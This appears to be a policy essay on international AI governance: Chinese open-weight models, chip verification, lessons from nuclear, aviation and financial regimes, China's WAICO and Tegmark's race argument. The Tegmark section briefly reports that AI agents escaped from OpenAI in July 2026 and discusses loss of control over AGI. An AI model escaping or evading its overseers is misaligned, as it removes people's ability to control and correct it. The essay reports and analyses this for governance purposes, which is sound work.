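American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely. The Republican chairs of two House committees investigated this for seven months and published their report in November 2026. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers probably compare prices more than most, so the share for the whole economy may be lower. But the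 figure also excludes companies that run downloaded models on their own computers.

Price is a major reason companies use Chinese models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. Companies also like being able to adapt the Chinese models. Airbnb has used Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere built its Cursor coding model on one of Moonshot's. The committees warned that ordinary security checks might miss hidden dangers in Chinese models. Uren finds this warning vague because the same is true of any AI system.

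The committees want the government to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Kyle Chan of Brookings told CNBC that a general ban could violate constitutional free speech protections, because the models are freely available online. He and another analyst thought procurement rules would be more workable.

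Such rules can affect private companies because many want government business. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". But SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, develops its own models and might have wanted the change anyway.

Chinese models are cheap, so cutting ties with Chinese AI would be expensive for coalition members. A universal standard could use this trade, because customers such as Airbnb and DoorDash could ask Alibaba and Moonshot for a common safety report. Such requests would work best on developers that sell access to their models or support for them, and criminals who download the weights would not ask for a report.

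### What verification between rivals would need

A binding agreement between the United States and China would require two kinds of checks. Each country would want to know that the other wasn't secretly training a model beyond an agreed limit, and that the other's declared models passed the agreed tests.

Belfield describes how inspectors might detect secret training. Every advanced chip would have a unique identity, and a registry would record who owned it and where it was. To check a chip's location, inspectors could send it a coded question and time the answer, which takes slightly longer to arrive from farther away. In another version of this check, if a chip doesn't answer in time, that suggests it is busy with undeclared work. Neither method shows what the chip is calculating. Inspectors would also visit randomly chosen racks in the largest data centres to check the chips for tampering.

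This would work best for new chips from a few cooperative suppliers. It would miss chips already smuggled into China, and it would also miss Huawei's chips unless Beijing agreed to add the same features. Nvidia has been working on a tool to locate its chips but has not released it yet. Belfield accepts that his plan would be much less attractive if frontier training stopped needing enormous data centres.

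Checking the models themselves is harder, because inspectors would need to use them without their safeguards and might need the weights. An inspector who copied the weights would have the whole product, which can't happen with a nuclear reactor. Chatham House, a British research institute, concludes that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. It thinks the United States has no incentive to bind its industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home. It expects that effective rules may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing would be worse for governments than cooperating.

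Inspections can start small and grow. The first nuclear arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow, in the early 1970s, relied on satellites and other methods that didn't require visits, because the Soviet Union had long refused to let inspectors in. Satellite images can also reveal a large data centre, but not what its chips are training. Belfield thinks an AI inspection agency would more likely begin among American allies, without China. It would then have no access to the Chinese laboratories that American officials most want to check.

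### What happened in four other fields

Nuclear trade combines universal inspections with a suppliers' club. The IAEA runs the inspections but doesn't control who can buy the equipment. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Since 1992 its rules have required most buyers to open all their nuclear activities to the IAEA, so a country that refuses inspections has trouble buying a reactor.

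The arrangement has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built their own. Iraq ran a secret programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. Two features would be hard to copy for AI. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the suppliers' group, whereas an AI coalition's controls are aimed at the rival power. The treaty also doesn't oblige the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept inspections, and an AI treaty with the same exemption for the leading powers would exempt nearly all frontier developers.

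In aviation, one country can enforce a standard that all countries share. Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited how well its member states supervise their airlines, but it can't ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately judges whether foreign governments meet ICAO's standards. If a government doesn't meet them, its airlines can't add flights to the United States, and American airlines can't sell seats on those airlines' flights under American flight codes.

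In 2015, ICAO published a warning about serious gaps in how Thailand certified its airlines, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. The US downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December. Thailand recertified its airlines and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017, but the US didn't restore the rating until 2025. These penalties mattered because an airline has to land in other countries to do business there, whereas an AI developer can publish its model's weights without ever entering the country where someone downloads them.

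The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows how a small group can put pressure on outsiders. In 2000 it listed 15 non-member countries and territories that it thought were failing to cooperate against money laundering. It later added eight more, and by 2006 all 23 had changed their laws or practices enough to come off the list. Besides its blacklist, the FATF now keeps a "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring. Banks grow wary of customers in listed countries, so a listing can hurt a country even when no government imposes a penalty. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that a country's capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after it was put on the grey list.

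The FATF has had much less success with Iran and North Korea, which had already lost most of their access to Western banks. China's AI developers have also lost access to chips, though to a lesser extent. A list like the FATF's for AI might push small countries to regulate their data centres, but it would have little effect on a country that was learning to manage without the goods on offer.

Biological weapons are the most discouraging precedent. The 1972 convention banning them has no inspectors or other system of verification, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. From 1995 states negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and accept visits. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats but would expose secrets of American companies and biodefence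 programmes. Belfield notes that the American drug industry had lobbied against the protocol to protect its trade secrets.

AI companies could make the same objection today. A laboratory that tests a model's knowledge of pathogens looks much like one that wants to exploit that knowledge, just as vaccine research can look like weapons research. AI is easier to monitor in one respect, because training a frontier model still takes a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town, while a biological weapons laboratory can fit in an ordinary building.

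### Certifying countries instead of companies

The aviation and banking examples helped inspire a plan that combines an open standard with the penalties of a club. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A first group of states, perhaps only a few major ones, would set up the organisation and agree on minimum standards for regulating AI. The organisation would then check whether each country's laws met the standards and whether its government enforced them.

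Trade would give other countries a reason to take part. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries AI chips. Trager, Kreps and Harack explain in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that the certification standards would include the import ban and could include the chip ban. A country that wanted to trade with the group would therefore have to help penalise those outside it.

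*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) distinguishes a basic version of certification, in which countries choose whether to restrict trade, from a strong one, in which they must write the restrictions into law before they can be certified. The strong version addresses a common weakness of sanctions. Governments usually have to agree to punish an offender, and any of them can hold out to protect its own trade. If the penalty were already in every member's law, the members would have to act together to avoid applying it.

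In the worked case, certification would give the company's government a reason to stop the release. If the government allowed a model that broke the agreed standards, it could lose its certificate, which would hurt exporters across the country. Many of them would have more political influence than one AI developer. Like Altman's forum, and unlike Amodei's coalition, the plan sets no political conditions, so China could qualify.

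The import ban would be hard to apply. Customs officers can't tell whether a factory used an uncertified model to design a toy or schedule its deliveries, and the ban would cover more goods as more companies use AI. Downloaded weights don't pass through customs. Trager and colleagues also exclude AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, so a government might move its most dangerous project into the army.

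The plan would work best on countries that need the group's trade more than the group needs theirs. China exports more goods than any other country, and a broad ban on Chinese goods would badly hurt the countries that imposed it. The United States might not qualify while its safety tests remain voluntary. If it didn't, its trading partners would have to bar American goods made with the help of American AI under the strong version.

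## Whether either model would split the world into rival sets of rules

Under Trager and colleagues' certification plan, a large economy that stayed uncertified would lose much of its trade with the certified group and might respond by forming its own. Amodei's coalition runs the same risk because it would deny chips to the country best able to set up a rival coalition. A universal body can also lead to fragmentation if it takes so long to agree that governments stop waiting for it.

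### What different laws, tests and institutions cost

When laws differ between countries, developers bear most of the cost. A company that sells a model in Europe, South Korea and California must follow three sets of rules. OpenAI can afford the lawyers, but a start-up may skip a market, leaving customers there without its product. Rules that contradict each other do more harm. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives an example from environmental law. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Climate negotiators wanted to cut these gases, but states did not agree on a remedy until 2016.

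Incompatible tests endanger the public because a regulator can't tell what a foreign result means. Suppose a model gives useful help with a pathogen in 2% of attempts. A laboratory that asks once will probably find nothing, while one that asks 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, if the attempts are independent). The first would probably pass the model and the second would probably fail it, although neither made a mistake.

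Rival institutions are hardest on poor countries and campaign groups. In the second half of 2026, a ministry that wanted to follow international AI policy needed people in Geneva and Shanghai in July, New York in September, and Paris and San Francisco in November. Each institution also has to hire from the same small pool of experts. Powerful states can move a subject to whichever forum suits them. Cihon and colleagues describe how rich countries shifted talks on intellectual property from a UN trade body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. A similar shift happened early on with AI. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, the United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, and the talks moved to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

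It is useful for countries to have different rules while nobody knows which ones work. If one country requires independent audits and its neighbour relies on incident reports, others can see which method catches more problems. Several institutions are also less likely to all fail together, and a company that wants to weaken the rules has to persuade more people, though the richest companies can afford to lobby everywhere. Variety in definitions is less useful, because countries would learn little from having ten definitions of an AI incident.

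### One institution or many

Cihon and colleagues considered whether a central institution should govern AI. The main difficulty they found is a trade-off between how many states take part and how much the rules demand of them. Negotiators weakened the legal obligations in the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States still left. A central AI body would probably have to "restrict membership to have teeth" or accept weak rules in return for wide participation, which is close to the choice between a coalition and a universal standard. The researchers didn't pick one. They thought a good central body could be worth having, but a badly designed one might be worse than fragmentation because it would block anything better.

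*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) concluded that the search for a single institution had already faded. It predicted a *regime complex*, a set of overlapping institutions with different members and tasks, none of which has authority over the others. Climate policy works this way, through a UN convention, a scientific panel, development banks and networks of cities. Governments can choose members to suit the task, work on several problems at once, and make progress without a treaty. The drawbacks are gaps, duplicated work and the risk that dissatisfied states will set up alternative bodies that undermine the existing ones. That risk is particularly high between the United States and China.

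This is a good description of 2026, and it makes the choice between the two models less stark, since a coalition could manage chips while a universal body handled test methods. But the term can make uncoordinated institutions sound like a system. Cihon and colleagues suggested three things to watch: whether the institutions' rules conflict, whether they work together, and whether anyone fills the gaps. There is little outright conflict so far, mostly because few of the international groups have binding rules. The Paris Call builds on the Norwegian-Finnish call, but Pax Silica has no formal link to its Chinese counterpart. The largest gap remains unfilled, since no international authority can restrict a dangerous model.

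*AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), which draws on 714 documents from the UN, the WTO, the OECD and NATO, also recommends practical agreements on one subject at a time rather than a comprehensive deal on principles. China belongs to only two of those four organisations, so the documents are a better guide to what Western governments would accept than to what China would.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

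The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the clearest candidate for a rival institution. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) counted 38 founding members in November, nine more than had signed the agreement in July. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Georgia and Serbia). No G7 or EU country had joined by October, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. The members have about 40% of the world's population according to national figures, less than the Chinese estimate of nearly half that SESEC repeats.

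Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviewed the WAICO agreement article by article. Any state may apply without meeting political or technical conditions, and a council of all the members approves applications. The council tries to decide by consensus. If it can't, a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend. If all 38 countries ratified and only the minimum of 26 attended, 18 votes would be enough. These rules don't give China a veto, but it may have more influence as host and donor, because the organisation can accept money from governments, companies and individuals if the council approves. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, the first of which was China's, so WAICO could begin with three members.

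WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its tasks include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people, encouraging open-source development and coordinating "governance rules and technical standards". None of them involves inspecting a laboratory or blocking a dangerous model. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and an AI weather warning system for 30 countries (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026).

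For now, WAICO competes with Pax Silica for partners more than it competes with anyone's safety rules, but its work on technical standards could change that. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will be pluralist or will lead members to adopt Chinese standards. Members could adopt those standards without voting on them. For example, a health ministry whose engineers trained on Chinese models and whose hospitals bought Chinese systems would find it easiest to use the Chinese tests too.

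### Whether American policy provoked it

Critics of a coalition say that it would drive China to organise the countries left out. The dates allow a rough check.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China |
| 17 October 2023 | The United States tightens the restrictions |
| 18 October 2023 | China announces its Global AI Governance Initiative |
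| October 2024 | Amodei proposes an "entente" of democracies |
| 23 July 2025 | Trump's AI Action Plan calls for exporting American AI to allies |
| 26 July 2025 | China proposes a world AI organisation |
| December 2025 | The United States launches Pax Silica |
| 17 June 2026 | Amodei and Hassabis propose a US-led alliance at Évian |
| 16 July 2026 | WAICO's founding members sign the agreement |

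China proposed WAICO more than four months before Pax Silica began and almost a year before the lunch at Évian, so the proposal can't have been a response to either. CGTN (2026) reported that Beijing said on the day of the lunch that it was speeding up the organisation's creation, but the project was well under way by then. The idea goes back at least to the 2023 initiative, which supported UN discussions about "an international institution" to govern AI, according to the International Business Times. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, called WAICO a "natural development" of that initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

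The chip controls came before all of this. China announced its initiative a day after the controls were tightened, which Global Partners Digital (2023), a digital rights group, took as a sign of how geopolitics shapes AI governance. A day is too short to write such a document, but the first controls were already a year old, and the Chinese text was clearly written with them in mind. In the initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and objected to disrupting the supply chain through monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". China probably wanted a larger part in making the rules anyway, and the controls gave it a grievance that other countries could share.

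Beijing has maintained this objection since. In June 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). In Shanghai the next month, Xi criticised the "overstretching" of national security concerns, as AP's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026) reported. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes a Chinese institute's analysis that contrasts WAICO's approach with an American one based on export controls and exclusive small groups. At WAICO's first summit, Iranian officials made a similar complaint about coercive measures, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

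In November China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. China risked little by asking, since Trump was never likely to accept, but WAICO's entry rules would have allowed the United States to join. China has so far responded to American exclusion by hosting an organisation that anyone can join. A real split would come only if either side made its partners choose between them.

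### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, expects a coalition to provoke something worse than a rival club. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) responds to Amodei's first version of the coalition, which aimed to gain a lead by "scaling quickly". Tegmark's criticism focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all mental tasks at least as well as people.

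Tegmark argues that if the West races to build AGI, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because he expects companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. Both sides would then lose no matter who finished first, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race is better off than the loser.

The first part of his argument resembles what international relations scholars call a *security dilemma*. One state arms to protect itself, a rival can't be sure the purpose is defensive and arms as well, and both end up less safe. Chip controls can work like this. Amodei wants them partly to gain time for safety work, but to Beijing they look like a plan to keep China weak. AP notes that the restrictions have spurred China to develop its own technology, which will eventually make the restrictions less effective.

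Supporters of a coalition reply that the race exists anyway. China wouldn't stop because America did, and a country that is ahead can at least slow down for safety by as much as its lead. Some invented numbers help to show where the two sides disagree. Let winning the race be worth 10 to a country, losing it −10, and an agreement by both sides to hold back 5. Loss of control is worth −100 to everyone. If *p* is the chance that whoever builds AGI loses control of it, then on average

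winning is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*,

losing is worth −10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = −10 − 90*p*.

Winning is better than losing whenever *p* is below 100%. At 10%, for example, winning is worth −1 and losing −19. A country that can't stop its rival should therefore race, as the coalition's supporters say. But once *p* exceeds about 4.5%, a country does better if both sides hold back than if it wins.

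An agreement may fail if the rival cheats and wins. With *p* at 10%, a country certain to win the race should prefer an agreement if the chance of cheating is below 25%. One reader of Tegmark's essay thought the main question was whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. If a rival's victory were as bad as loss of control, at −100, an agreement would be worth making only if the chance of cheating were below about 6%. People who fear autocracy most therefore need the best verification before they can accept a deal. Another reader objected that the winning move is agreement, which is different from refusing to play.

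Events have tested some of these premises. AI has advanced about as quickly as both men expected, and control has not kept up. The agents that escaped from OpenAI in July 2026 were far from taking over the world, but Tegmark's worry is harder to dismiss than it was in 2024. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite the chip export controls, which supports the claim that China would race regardless. It doesn't prove the claim, because the controls began before ChatGPT came out, so nobody can observe what China would have done without them. The claim that export controls rule out cooperation now looks too strong, since Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel while the controls were in force.

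The most important claim for a coalition, that a lead gives developers time to work on safety, is still mostly untested. It depends on developers using the time that way, and the US government has not required them to.

Tegmark would have each country adopt binding safety standards out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. The United States has not done so. Under his plan, companies could sell "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, but AGI would have to wait until its makers could show that it was safe. Regulators would later compare and harmonise their rules. He expects that the United States and China would then join in "strong-arming the rest of the world" to follow. The plan would therefore start with separate national rules and could end with two countries imposing theirs on everyone else, which would again raise Ryan's objection about legitimacy.

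### How universal talks stall and split

Universal negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut, according to figures that Cihon and colleagues cite. They expect talks on AI to be especially slow because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and because companies know more than governments.

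Talks can also split inside a universal organisation, as the UN's talks on cyber security did. The small group of government experts that produced 11 voluntary norms in 2015 failed to agree on a report in 2017, largely because its members disagreed about how international law applies to cyber operations, including the right to self-defence. In late 2018 the General Assembly passed two competing resolutions. An American-backed one set up another expert group with 25 member states, and a Russian-backed one set up a working group open to every UN member. Many governments voted for both. For the next two years, diplomats discussed much the same subjects in both groups, which was a strain for countries that had only one official to send.

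The two tracks then came back together. Both groups adopted reports by consensus in the spring of 2021 and reaffirmed the 2015 norms. A second open working group ran until July 2025, when states agreed to create the single permanent body that now handles the subject. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* calls cyberspace a cautionary tale of extreme fragmentation, but in this case the split mainly wasted time. It produced neither two sets of norms nor binding rules, and seven years later the members had agreed on little of substance beyond what they had accepted at the start.

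Cybercrime law stayed divided. Russia refused to join the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime and pressed for a UN treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Governments now have two overlapping treaties to choose from. A country that wants evidence from a foreign server must check which treaty, if either, the other country has joined.

### Wi-Fi and its Chinese rival

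Technical standards have split in the same way. In 2003 China announced that all wireless networking equipment sold there would have to use its own security standard, WAPI, instead of Wi-Fi's. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with a short list of Chinese companies, some of them competitors, to get the secret encryption method. Intel said it would stop selling its wireless chips in China, and three members of President Bush's cabinet wrote to Beijing to object. In April 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely.

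China then took WAPI to the joint technical committee of ISO and IEC, the parent of today's AI subcommittee. In 2006 the national bodies voted it down and approved the Wi-Fi security standard backed by American engineers. Chinese officials complained that the process had been unfair. WAPI survived in China, where for some years regulators wouldn't approve a phone with Wi-Fi unless it also supported WAPI. The first iPhones officially sold there, in 2009, had no Wi-Fi, and the version that arrived the following year supported both Wi-Fi and WAPI.

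The split did little harm, because a phone can support two standards. Most users never knew that WAPI existed. Market size mattered more than the vote, since manufacturers wanted to sell the same device everywhere and China wanted to export the devices it made. A developer could also put a model through both an American test and a Chinese one, at some expense. Complying with both sets of rules would be harder if one required a developer to give something valuable to a competitor, as foreign companies feared WAPI's secret encryption would. A test that needs full access to a model's weights would raise the same fear.

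### Shared tests under separate institutions

Governments on both sides already agree on much of what to test for. Since the Bletchley Declaration, Chinese institutions have described some of the risks in more detail. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety group in Beijing, published a framework for frontier risks that covers cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. China's official AI safety framework, revised that September, also includes loss of human control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Apart from manipulation, these are nearly the same risks as those listed in the Paris Call.

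The United States and China also agree to some extent on method. In its 2023 initiative, China called for a testing system based on levels of risk, and both countries work on AI standards in SC 42. But agreeing on a list of dangers is much easier than agreeing on a procedure, and Washington and Beijing have only talked about exchanging test methods.

American and Chinese laboratories could follow the same published test procedure without a common institution, even if their governments belonged to different groups, much as factories in both countries use the same units of measurement. Keeping the tests the same over time would take more work. If Hassabis's American body revised its tests every quarter and a Chinese one revised them every year, the results would soon stop being comparable, so someone would have to keep track of the versions.

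Another problem is that neither country will show the other its best test questions about pathogens. Open-weight models offer a partial solution. Laboratories in both countries could download the same model, test it with their own secret questions and compare the scores. If the scores were close, each laboratory would have some reason to trust the other's results on models it couldn't examine. If they weren't, the laboratories could look for the cause without revealing anything about their countries' closed models.

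Even if the scores were identical, American rules might classify a model as too dangerous to release while Chinese rules allowed it, or the reverse. For open-weight models, the most permissive government's decision would then apply to everyone.
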